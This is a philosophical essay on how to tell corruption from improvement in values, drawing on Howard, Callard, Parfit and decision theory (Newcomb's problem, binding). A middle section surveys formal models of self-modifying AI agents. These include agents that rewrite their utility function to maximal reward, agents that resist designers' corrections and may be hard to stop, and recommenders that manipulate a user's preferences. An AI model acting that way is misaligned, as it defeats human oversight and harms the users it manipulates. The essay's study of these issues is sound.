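Howard's most vivid example comes from A. J. Liebling. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns appeared on television in Paris and blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. His father might have defended himself beforehand by saying, "He'll be glad I did it." He would have been right, but that obviously wouldn't have justified breaking a child's legs.

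A natural explanation is that the father would have produced the gladness he was appealing to. John Rawls raised a similar objection about a psychiatrist who considers using shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical beliefs. The patient may sincerely approve afterward, but Rawls thinks this is irrelevant to whether the treatment is justified. Howard finds the objection too sweeping, since every value has some cause. A child who dreads piano lessons may grow up to love music and be able to explain what is good about it. The lessons caused her approval, but they also gave her reasons for it.

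Howard explains the clown's case using Jon Elster's idea of *adaptive preferences*. On Elster's account, people form these preferences unconsciously in response to shrinking options, and come to prefer something they can still have. Elster looks at how a preference arises, so he does not first have to judge whether its object is bad. Other philosophers include such a judgment in their definitions, for example by counting a preference as adaptive only if the person ends up preferring something worse.

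The father has to admit that broken legs will leave his son with fewer options, since he is breaking them to make the boy a clown. Even if he thinks clowning is the finest profession, he cannot tell whether his son will value it or only make the best of what is left. If he leaves the boy's legs alone, the son will be glad of that too, and nobody will have reason to distrust his gladness. Howard's comparison therefore favors leaving them alone.

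According to Howard, Stevie's mother is in a different position because she can reasonably believe that a deaf child who learns sign language has as wide a range of worthwhile lives open to him as a child with an implant. She can also reasonably believe that many of the obstacles he will meet come from how society treats deaf people. She then has little reason to dismiss his later gladness as adaptive. Howard concedes that this account simplifies a complicated debate.

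Elster's idea gives the young Russian no reason to discount the landowner's preferences. If he keeps the estate, he can still give it away at fifty, but signing removes the option of keeping it. The preference to suspect would be the one he expressed if he signed, lost his ideals and then said he had never really wanted an estate. Comfort can change people's values without removing any of their options, and an agent that could rewrite its own goals to make them easy to satisfy could be glad of almost any outcome.

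Governments face a related problem when they use *nudges*, which steer people toward a choice without removing options, for example by putting the annual flu shot at the top of a list. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves." In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) note that one might think this test both respects people's judgments and, to the extent that they are uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made them better off, promotes their welfare.

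The test works best when people already know what they want. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes nudges that help people satisfy clear existing preferences or overcome a self-control problem from nudges that shape the preferences people have afterward. In one of his examples, quoted by Collins (2018) in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, a woman is automatically enrolled, say by her employer, in a cheap health plan with limited coverage. She is content and does not want to switch, but she would have been equally content with a more generous plan if that had been the default. Both defaults pass the test, so the employer cannot use it to choose between them.

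Paul and Sunstein argue that life-changing choices create the same difficulty, because people may be happy whichever way they choose. They suggest that comparing people's welfare directly might settle some of these cases, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

Pettigrew describes a case in which the test gives a clear answer that seems wrong. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child, although he is firmly against it. He comes to love the child. When he learns what the government did, he says he is happy it did so, because he would not have adopted otherwise. The nudge passes the test, but it still looks like an attack on his freedom to run his own life.

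One problem is that a person can be glad of a result without approving of how it came about. Howard imagines a father who gambles his child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy to have the money and still think her father had no business risking it. The adoptive father in Pettigrew's example could likewise cherish his child and condemn the government, but the example is difficult because he does not condemn it.

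### What the enjoyment is worth

Future gladness can also matter because enjoyment is good in itself. Howard thinks that if someone at a karaoke night would be glad to have sung and would regret staying in her seat, she has a good enough reason to sing. Little else is at stake, so she does not have to ask whether her gladness is evidence of some further benefit.

The landowner's comfort is a real good too, and the young man should count it, even if he thinks the peasants' need matters far more. He should not then treat the landowner's satisfaction as separate evidence that keeping the estate was right. The landowner may well say that his comfort was worth more than the peasants' having the land, but years of that comfort will have helped persuade him.

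## Agents that can choose their successors' goals and decision rules

Comfort may change the young Russian's values, but he cannot choose the ones he will have at fifty. A program that can rewrite its own code could directly choose its successor's values and decision rule. Computer scientists have built formal models of such agents to find out which changes they would make. The models leave out much of what makes the Russian's case hard, but researchers can use them to prove what happens when an agent judges the future by one set of values rather than another.

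In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions still pursue it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagined a malicious arsonist giving a book-loving agent the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against what it used to want. If it foresaw the change, it would consider it a disaster, however satisfied its later self would be.

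Omohundro allows a few exceptions. An agent might have the odd goal of keeping its own stored utility function at zero, which it could best achieve by overwriting that function. Another agent might delete parts of its utility function to save memory if it expected never to use them. He thinks neither case is likely to matter much. He is more interested in Carl Shulman's suggestion that an agent might give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then show other agents this desire to deter them.

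Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the main argument into a proof. In his model, a *policy* takes the history so far and returns an action and the policy that will choose next. He shows that the best policy by the agent's present utility function always returns itself as the next policy. If another policy were strictly better, it would have to choose a better action or a better successor than the original at some later point. But the original already chooses the best available pair at every point. Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only if another is strictly better.

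### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the argument works only if the agent evaluates its future in a particular way. In their model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that sets either the policy or the utility function the agent will use at the next step. Since a policy fixes every choice, replacing it can change the agent's decision rule as well as its values.

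A utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1. Later scores count for less, because the agent multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Let u₁ be the present utility function, u₂ the next one, and h₁, h₂ and so on the history up to the end of each step. The three kinds of agent maximize different things:

- A *hedonistic* agent maximizes the expected value of u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …, so whatever utility function it will have by then judges each step.
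- An *ignorant* agent maximizes the expected value of u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …. It uses its present utility function throughout, but it assumes that its present policy will choose every later action, even if it has just replaced that policy.
- A *realistic* agent maximizes the same sum as the ignorant agent, but it predicts later actions from the policies that will actually choose them.

The main example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. The interface has a bug. If the program types a certain command instead of a move, its utility function becomes 1 in every situation.

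Some invented numbers show how the three agents differ. Suppose the program would average 0.6 per step if it kept trying to win, and 0.1, by its original utility function, if it stopped caring. If γ is 0.9, a constant score is worth ten times as much in total, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Counting from the step after the change, the options have these values:

| Agent | Keep the utility function | Set it to 1 | Result |
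|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Sets it to 1 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Is indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each row. It is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to set its utility to 1 everywhere, because the total is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. The agent may then play chess terribly. In the worst case they describe, it cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, and people may have difficulty stopping it.

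An ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that differ only in which modification they make at some step. It therefore has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. A person makes a similar mistake if she joins the police because she assumes she will stay as independent as she is now.

The theorem about realistic agents applies to those that start with an optimal policy. At every later step, such an agent's current policy will choose an action just as good, by the original utility function, as the one the first policy would have chosen. The proof shows step by step that an optimal policy never selects a successor that would choose worse after some possible percept (the agent's next observation), because doing so would lower the expected total utility. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but its choices will be no worse by its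 original values. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true for ignorant agents. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

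### What "harmless" assumes

They measure harm by the agent's initial utility function, and they admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by this measure. The more informative results are that the other two kinds of agent fail, and that designers do not have to make self-modification unpleasant to prevent bad changes. Omohundro doubts that making it unpleasant would work, because an agent averse to editing its own code might build another agent to run the edited version.

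None of this shows that the initial utility function is good. Once the book burner exists, it has the same reason to protect its love of fires as its predecessor had to protect its love of books. The young Russian and the landowner could each use the theorem to defend his own values against the other's.

Everitt and colleagues give three examples of the trouble this causes. If designers try to correct a mistake in a realistic agent's utility function, the agent will resist. If they want its utility function to change as it learns what people value, it will rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run and the agent does not value exploration for its own sake. A young man who protected his socialism in this way would avoid meeting anyone who had seen gifts of land go badly.

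One way around the problem is to build uncertainty about the agent's goals into its utility function. Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which an agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on what it observes. Learning then changes these probabilities by a method the agent already accepts, so the agent has no reason to prevent the change. But someone still has to choose the pool and decide what counts as evidence, and a realistic agent would protect those choices as firmly as a simpler agent protects a single goal.

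The proofs also assume that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an agent that instead divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday, the agent learns that it will have to choose between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the rewards are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16. The agent therefore has a reason on Monday to change its successor's utility function, even though that function has the same formula as its own and has not been corrupted. It could rewrite the formula to keep counting days from Monday, so that on Tuesday the rewards would still be worth 8 and 10.

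A further assumption is that the environment's responses do not depend on which modifications the agent has made. This excludes Shulman's deterrent, which works only because others respond to it. Suppose an agent faces a 50 percent chance of an attack in which it would lose 100, for an expected loss of 50. If it visibly gives itself a desire to retaliate, the chance falls to 5 percent, but if attacked it will lose another 200 by taking revenge. Its expected loss is then 0.05 × 300, or 15. A realistic agent would make this change even though its successor would want revenge and it does not want revenge now. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent might protect itself from blackmail in the same way, by acquiring an intrinsic dislike of giving in.

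### Choosing for someone whose preferences one can change

An agent can also shape a successor other than itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a system whose actions affect both a person's situation and the person's *reward function*, which gives each of the system's actions a numerical score. The same action can therefore get a different score after the person changes.

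In their main example, a recommender system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob does not want to see the content, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing the content for *n* steps scores −100 + 100(*n* − 1), which is positive when *n* is more than two. Over ten steps the total is 800, so a system that judges each step by Bob's preferences at that step will make him a conspiracy theorist. Pettigrew rejected a similar theory for people planning their own lives.

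Judging by Bob's initial preferences avoids this. Each of the ten showings then scores −100, for a total of −1,000, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system first learns his preferences, then by that standard it should keep showing him the content. If he later loses interest, it should win him back and ignore what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, a one-person version of the lock-in that could affect a whole society. Retraining the system on Bob's latest preferences may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same.

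Initial preferences can also require a change that makes the later self miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. In their version, he will hate the life once he has it, and each further step of encouragement from his AI assistant scores −10 by his new preferences. The assistant should nevertheless talk him into becoming a poet and keep him from quitting, if it is judged by his original preferences.

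They compare eight objectives in all:

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Gives earlier preferences no weight, so influencing Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Can lock in bad preferences or make a later self miserable |
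| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and would still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the preferences at each step, if these develop as they would have without the system | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate result only | Can favor clickbait that later costs people's trust, and prevents useful planning |
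| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone must first decide which set that is |
| ParetoUD | By all the preferences the person could come to have, each of which must rank the policy at least as high as doing nothing | May leave only doing nothing |

The "UD" in the last row stands for unambiguous desirability. If several policies pass that test, the system chooses one for which every alternative that is better by one set of preferences is worse by another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. If the Russian applied the same test to his two sets of values and treated not signing as doing nothing, he could not sign, because signing is worse than not signing by the landowner's values.

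Carroll and colleagues' examples are simple and show only that each objective fails in some cases. An objective might still work well in a setting where those cases do not come up. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people often help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and they hope AI assistants could do the same.

A deeper difficulty is that we cannot tell from the scores alone which influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. Bob could be like Howard's piano pupil, who dreads the first lesson. That lesson scores −100, and each later one scores +100. Most people would then want the system to influence him. Any formula based only on the scores and how they change gives the same result for both Bobs.

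### The same values with a different decision rule

An agent may also want its successor to use a different decision rule even if its values never change. The standard example is *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either a closed box or both that box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box. Otherwise it left the box empty.

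Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever rule a person uses, and she cares only about money:

| Rule | If the prediction is right | If it is wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by what one should expect given that one performs it. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains $1 million, so the theory recommends taking only that box. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the act would cause. The closed box is already full or empty, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so the theory recommends taking both.

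The advice changes if a causal decision theorist learns of the problem before the predictor makes its prediction. If she can install a rule that will govern her later choice, that rule will affect the prediction. She should therefore install the one-box rule, which has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for the two-box rule. The one-box rule is better whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself at this point should do so, although he does not think anyone can rationally decide to take one box once the prediction has been made. On his view, someone who has bound herself makes no decision when she reaches the boxes, because she is carrying out a plan like an automaton.

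The rule also has to stay in place until she chooses. If she could return to causal decision theory at the last moment, she would take both boxes, and a good predictor would expect this and leave the closed box empty.

The timing of the prediction also matters. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers a predictor who makes the prediction before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can affect the prediction, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to install the one-box rule, even though people who take one box will still usually end up richer. A comment on *Can you control the past*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related point about "Son-of-CDT," a nickname for the rule that causal decision theory would choose as its replacement. An agent using it would take one box if the prediction came after the replacement and both if it came before, although the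 boxes and payoffs are the same. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* proposes a rule that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem without any earlier binding.

It is less clear whether someone with no particular reason to expect Newcomb's problem should install a one-box rule. Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the closed box only if she finds that the person would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this case, but someone with the one-box rule gets $1,000, while someone with the two-box rule gets $1,001,000. If the predictor and the demon never make mistakes, the one-box rule gains $999,000 in one problem and loses $1 million in the other, so whether to install it depends on which problem is more likely.

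A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, because people give opportunities to those they judge trustworthy, while few reward untrustworthiness. That is plausible for trust, but Schwarz answers that real people also care about honesty, their reputations and each other. If so, many would be trustworthy without a special decision rule, which weakens the case for installing one.

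### Binding without corruption

Binding can help even when nobody is predicting anything. Meacham discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking one more piece never changes whether she takes infinitely many, so she is always better off taking it, and she ends up with −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

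By binding, Meacham means having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a plan. He distinguishes this from having the willpower to carry out a plan, which is closer to resolute choice. Willpower would not help Eve if she always follows standard decision theory, because keeping to the plan would mean refusing the next piece when the theory requires her to take it.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, blame Eve's inability to bind herself rather than her decision rule. Meacham uses the name *Binding Principle* for the general idea that a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He rejects the principle, comparing it to an earlier attempt to excuse decision theories by blaming agents for being unable to randomize their choices. Schwarz is more sympathetic to the idea that a perfectly rational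 agent would be able to bind itself. Even if the Binding Principle were true, it would not excuse causal decision theory in the case where the prediction comes before birth, because binding cannot help there.

Meacham's notion of a *self-recommending* rule helps separate these cases from the Russian's. A decision rule recommends itself if, by its own standards, behaving as the rule requires is among the best ways to behave. Meacham sets aside three reasons a rule might fail this test that aren't flaws in the rule. An agent may expect to lose information, such as how a coin landed. She may expect not to follow the rule, like an alcoholic who plans to go to a bar and stay sober. Or she may expect her values to change, like someone who now cares about everyone's happiness but will later care only about money. This last reason is the Russian's problem. Causal decision theory fails the test in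 Eve's case even though none of these reasons applies. Evidential decision theory fails it in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where it recommends taking both once the agent can see what they contain.

The person who installs a one-box rule will want money just as much when she reaches the boxes. She may be annoyed at leaving $1,000 behind, but by her values at that time she is far better off for having bound herself. If the Russian landowner's ideals fade, however, the document will leave him much worse off by the values he holds then.

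The two kinds of binding also differ in whether outsiders must know about them. The document can stop the landowner from keeping the land even if nobody outside the family hears of it, but the one-box rule helps only if the predictor can detect it. An agent that gives itself a desire to retaliate also needs others to detect that desire, but it gives its successor a new value as well. If the deterrent fails, the successor will want revenge even at the expense of its other interests, which the original agent would have thought pointless.

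## How to tell corruption from improvement

The young Russian thinks that becoming a contented landowner would corrupt him, but so far his only evidence is that he dislikes the man he expects to become. Suppose a nobleman in 1700 had foreseen that his descendants would think it monstrous to own serfs and would live happily without them. He might have concluded for the same reason that the family was heading for ruin, and we think he would have been wrong.

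The symmetry objection is that a change can look corrupt by one's present values without being bad. Earlier people, and often one's own younger self, would have called many of those values corrupt.

The objection shows that people sometimes see corruption where there is none, but it does not show that present values are useless as a guide. Anyone who cites the end of serfdom as progress is trusting her present judgment that serfdom was wrong. If she trusted none of her present values, she would have no examples of progress and no reason to think the nobleman mistaken.

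Nor does it show that later values are usually better. Suppose a society's values drifted at random. Each generation would still tend to agree more with its parents than with its great-grandparents, because their values would have had less time to drift apart. Looking back, people would see their ancestors' views slowly approach their own, which would look like moral progress even if there had been none.

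Parfit worries that it is presumptuous to rank one's own values first, but he also thinks it may be absurd to tell someone that he must not value more what he does value more. He finds this puzzling and leaves the question open.

The young man needs some sign of corruption besides his own disagreement. Two cases help to compare the tests that might supply one. The first is the young man at fifty, after many years of owning the estates. The second is a friend from his student days, a zealot who thought the cause justified killing and who cut off his brother for taking a government post. At forty-five the friend still wants reform, but he no longer thinks anyone should die for it, and he dines with his brother every week. He changed because he got tired, had children and came to like some of the people he had once wanted to destroy, not because of any argument.

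### Judging the new values

The most direct test is to look at the content of the later values. A man who comes to enjoy floggings has changed for the worse, however the change happened. The zealot has become less cruel, so by this test he has improved.

Tests based on the content of values work best in cases where almost nobody needs them, and this one is less useful for judging the landowner. His values aren't on a short list of bad ones, such as cruelty and treachery. A list long enough to condemn him would have to include the belief that a man may keep a large inherited estate, which is what his two selves disagree about. The nobleman of 1700 would also have had a list of bad values, and it might have included contempt for one's inherited rank.

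It is hard to do without them altogether, though. If someone reasoned calmly with all the relevant facts and came to love cruelty, most people would conclude that his reasoning had gone wrong, even if they couldn't find the mistake.

### Judging how they came about

Another test is how the change came about. A change is more likely to be an improvement if it came from information, argument or experience, and more likely to be corruption if it came from drugs, flattery, fatigue or self-interest. Both of the Russian's selves could accept this test without first agreeing about land. The process looks sound if the landowner changed his mind after watching three villages fail on donated land, but not if he changed it after years of dinners with a steward who praised his judgment.

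Errors that can be checked provide some independent evidence about which processes to distrust. Tired people make more mistakes in arithmetic, and people who stand to gain from a conclusion often misjudge ordinary facts in its favor. It is reasonable to expect fatigue and self-interest to mislead people about values too, although nobody has a list of correct values to check against.

But the test classes the zealot's change as corruption, because it came from fatigue and affection. It also handles Huckleberry Finn's case poorly. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck believes he has a duty to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but feels drawn to protect him. *Aspiration summary* (2023), an online digest of a book by the philosopher Agnes Callard, presents Huck as someone who should give up the outlook he reasons from and keep the one he only feels. A test that favored argument over feeling would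 recommend the opposite.

Traveling with Jim surely counts as experience, but the landowner can say the same about living on his estate. Someone then has to decide which experiences teach people something and which only make them comfortable.

The young man's own values also have causes. In the blog post *More On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that the values people consciously profess serve less to guide their decisions than to make a good impression and show which groups they belong to. This is speculation, but it could easily be true of a student radical. If the young man's socialism came from wanting his friends' approval and the landowner's conservatism came from his dinners, the test counts against both.

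A conclusion can have a suspicious cause and still be true. Serfs, for example, had an obvious interest in ending serfdom, and they were right that it should end.

### Asking the earlier self and the later one

Under an endorsement test, a change counts as an improvement if the earlier self would accept it after understanding how it came about. If the young man could read an honest biography of himself up to the age of fifty, an account of famine on donated land might lead him to admit that he had not known the risks, but an account of the dinners and the steward would disgust him. The test seems well suited to his decision about signing, because it separates the two kinds of change by standards he already accepts.

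It also lets the earlier self veto the change. The zealot would reject his biography because it would contain everything his comrades had warned him about, including family life and friendship with the enemy.

*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) argues that people cannot create new values by endorsing them, and the same argument shows why an endorsement test tends to favor changes that the earlier values already support. Suppose a woman has exactly three values and wants to assess the first. If she judges it by all three, she has already assumed that it is worth holding. If she asks whether someone with only the other two should adopt it, the answer is about someone else. If she asks whether it fits with the other two, she may conclude that she ought not to hold it, but that conclusion does not make her stop holding it.

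The young man may not be able to understand the biography fully, either. According to *Aspiration summary*, David Sobel has argued that nobody could be fully informed about every point of view, because some exclude each other. The young man can read that he will love the house, but he may be unable to imagine feeling that love while he thinks of the house as stolen.

Endorsement can also be too permissive if it happens in small steps. Suppose the young man starts out intending to give away everything, and each year he would accept, with full understanding, keeping one more tenth of the land. After ten years he keeps it all. Each self endorsed the next, but the original self would have been appalled by the last one. Requiring the original self to approve the final result solves this problem but restores the zealot's veto.

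A reversal test checks whether the later self could still understand and answer the earlier one. The landowner has probably learned something if he can state the case for giving away the land as well as he once did and say where it goes wrong. If he laughs and changes the subject, he may only have forgotten the argument.

John Stuart Mill used a related idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he proposed ranking two pleasures by asking people who know both. He acknowledged that many people with noble enthusiasms in youth become lazy and selfish with age, but he believed they had already lost the capacity for the first way of living, rather than comparing the two and preferring the second. If the landowner has lost that capacity too, his contentment is weak evidence about which life is better.

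However, a landowner who debates well could pass this test without being right, and some good changes fail it. *Aspiration summary* describes John McDowell's view that a virtuous person does not weigh the reasons for behaving badly, because they do not strike her as relevant. The mellowed zealot may likewise be unable to recall why cutting off his brother seemed necessary. If his younger self demanded an answer, he might only be able to say that he no longer thinks that way, and the laughing landowner could say the same.

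Because the tests fail in different cases, agreement among them is some evidence that their verdict is right. Suppose that flattery changed the landowner, that his younger self would have rejected the change if he had known this, and that the landowner can no longer say what he used to believe or why. The young man would then have reason to call the change a corruption, even without assuming that socialism is true. The content test is the only one the zealot clearly passes. I expect most people would say that he has improved, and they would be relying mainly on the judgment that his old hatred was bad.

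### Working toward values one does not yet have

The tests treat present values as something to protect, and are used to decide which changes to allow. Callard thinks that in much of life people instead seek out new values. They go to college, fall in love and take up music partly to acquire values that they cannot yet fully appreciate. She calls this *aspiration*.

Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names the student Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who only wants a good grade. Jane wants a good grade too, and she may promise herself chocolate for sitting through a symphony. But she would refuse a shortcut that got her the grade without bringing her closer to loving music. She cannot say exactly what she hopes to find in music. Callard calls Jane's reasons *proleptic*, meaning that what moves her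 now, such as the grade, stands in for a reason she will grasp only later.

Callard develops her account in response to a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values I already have, I am only working out what I cared about all along. If it does not, it must have come from chance or outside influence, so I did not bring about the change myself. Callard denies that the earlier self has to supply the standard. Whether Jane's efforts succeed depends on the music lover she is trying to become, whom she looks up to and tries to understand.

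Callard lets the earlier self overrule a temptation such as a smoker's craving, because the earlier self was thinking more clearly. But it has no such advantage when a person changes by learning to value something new. Coming first doesn't give it authority either, because even earlier selves would then have a better claim.

She compares a developing person to a boat that its sailors must rebuild at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. The sailors cannot step off the boat, but they could gradually turn it from a rowboat into a warship, or even an airplane. The self-modifying programs that protect their original utility functions are more like sailors who replace each rotten plank with an identical one.

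This is a good argument against protecting all of one's present values, but it does not answer the young Russian's main complaint. He thinks his view about the land is right, not just that he held it first. He also expects to become a contented landowner without trying to. *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* (Thomason 2019) gives a harmless example of this kind of drift. Someone exercises early because she has no other free time, begins to wake early on other days, and eventually discovers that she is a morning person. She may be able to say what is good about mornings, but she never aspired to like them.

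Suppose instead that the young man suspects that caring for one place over generations has some value, and spends a summer with an uncle who does it well. That could be aspiration, and a document that rules out keeping the land would cut it short. But he might have trouble telling whether he was learning to value stewardship or finding an excuse to stay rich. Thomason asks how a person can know whether she is starting to like yoga or only telling herself so. This is especially hard to know if she thinks she ought to like it, and her friends may not be able to tell either.

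Callard also holds that nobody can aspire to something bad. She thinks a would-be gangster is merely ambitious for things like money and power, because being a gangster offers no further value to learn to appreciate. Thomason worries that this makes the idea of value too moral. The singer Lemmy Kilmister wanted Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock and roll band in the world, and she can imagine the band working toward that by playing louder and faster. If Callard is right, we have to judge whether the young man's goal is good before we can tell whether he is aspiring at all. On Thomason's broader view, his aspiring is weaker evidence that he will become a better person.

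Katsafanas doubts that we need proleptic reasons to explain any of this. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier and he noticed more to enjoy, until he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage. Jane has ordinary reasons too, since music seems valuable to her and people she respects love it. In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson makes the related complaint that Callard's learners respect their pursuits intellectually but don't actually want to engage in them.

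This simpler account seems enough for most cases. A person whose present values include curiosity and respect for other people's judgment can protect those values and still take the music class, without giving her later self any special authority. But the account depends on her having people to learn from. Katsafanas points out that all of Callard's aspirants have models to follow, and that Callard does not discuss anyone who aspires to value something that nobody else values. The first person to think serfdom wrong may have been in that position.

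### What metaethics changes

*Moral realists* believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, corruption takes a person further from the moral truth and improvement brings her closer. This makes error and progress easy to explain. The nobleman was wrong about serfdom much as someone can be wrong about the distance to Moscow, and his descendants corrected the mistake.

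A realist can accept that a later self may see the truth better, but cannot tell from realism alone which self does. Parfit notes that even someone trying to follow timelessly valid values can do no better than act on the values he now believes are valid. The tests matter to a realist because they provide evidence about whose judgment to trust.

A simple *subjectivist* thinks that "the peasants ought to have the land" means roughly "I want the peasants to have the land." The young man and the landowner then do not contradict each other, because each correctly reports what he wants. On this view, the nobleman's disapproval would be no evidence that we are mistaken, so the symmetry objection fails. For the same reason, the charge of corruption would give the landowner no evidence that he is mistaken.

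More careful subjectivists appeal to what a person would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly. On this view, the young man is mistaken if he would change his mind on learning how gifts of land turn out, and a person makes progress by coming closer to what she would want under those conditions. But the young man and the landowner might know the same facts, think equally clearly and still want different things, in which case neither is mistaken.

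Callard's view conflicts with *internalism*, the view that a person's reasons must be reachable by sound reasoning from her present desires. In *Proleptic Reasons*, she argues that learning a new value is not a way of satisfying old ones, so an aspirant's reasons cannot be internal. Someone who accepts Katsafanas's account of running could reply that these reasons are internal.

*Expressivists* think moral claims express attitudes without reporting them. On this view, when the young man says that keeping the land would be wrong even if he came to approve of it, he is expressing disapproval that extends to futures in which he approves. He disagrees with the landowner because their attitudes conflict. According to Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, to think that one might be wrong is to think that some improvement in one's outlook would change one's mind.

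Andy Egan found a problem with Blackburn's account in "Quasi-Realism and Fundamental Moral Error" (2007). Suppose a man holds a view that would survive every change he would count as an improvement. Other people can say that he is mistaken, but on Blackburn's account it is hard to see how he can allow that he might be. A zealot who sees every doubt as a temptation would be in this position.

Most people are not, because their values include views about how to change their minds. The young man may admire people who revise their opinions when they learn something, and despise people whose opinions follow their income. He can then approve in advance of changes he cannot predict, while calling others corrupt. An expressivist can therefore use the same tests as a realist, but for a different reason. The realist distrusts flattery because it leads people away from the truth, whereas the expressivist's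 distrust expresses an attitude about how people should form their values. This difference may not matter much when the young man decides whether to sign.

### A bias toward what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues that people can have reason to resist a change even when they know it is an improvement. He defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and they can value it because of their own relation to it. Someone might refuse to exchange her grandmother's house for a finer one for both reasons. Cohen also suggests, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given. A large enough improvement can still outweigh the bias.

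Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing is conservative by nature, since to value something is partly to see reasons to sustain it. Someone who claimed to value a forest but saw no reason to preserve it would be hard to understand.

If a person's ideals are themselves valuable, Cohen's bias might apply to them. The young man could then resist trading his socialism for a slightly better outlook without calling the change a corruption. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) consider a similar extension in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, asking whether the bias gives people a reason not to use enhancement technologies on themselves.

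The argument is harder to extend to ideals. Valuing the peasants' welfare gives the young man a reason to sustain it, but not necessarily a reason to keep caring about it. If the peasants already held the land securely, they would lose nothing when he stopped caring. The argument works better for things that consist partly of people's caring about them, such as friendships and religious traditions.

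A critic might say that Cohen has only made *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer something because it is the current state of affairs, sound respectable. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) describes experiments in which people choose an option more often when the experimenters present it as the status quo. Nebel also recalls that when Coca-Cola replaced its classic formula in 1985, customers objected to losing the old drink, although the new one had done better in blind taste tests.

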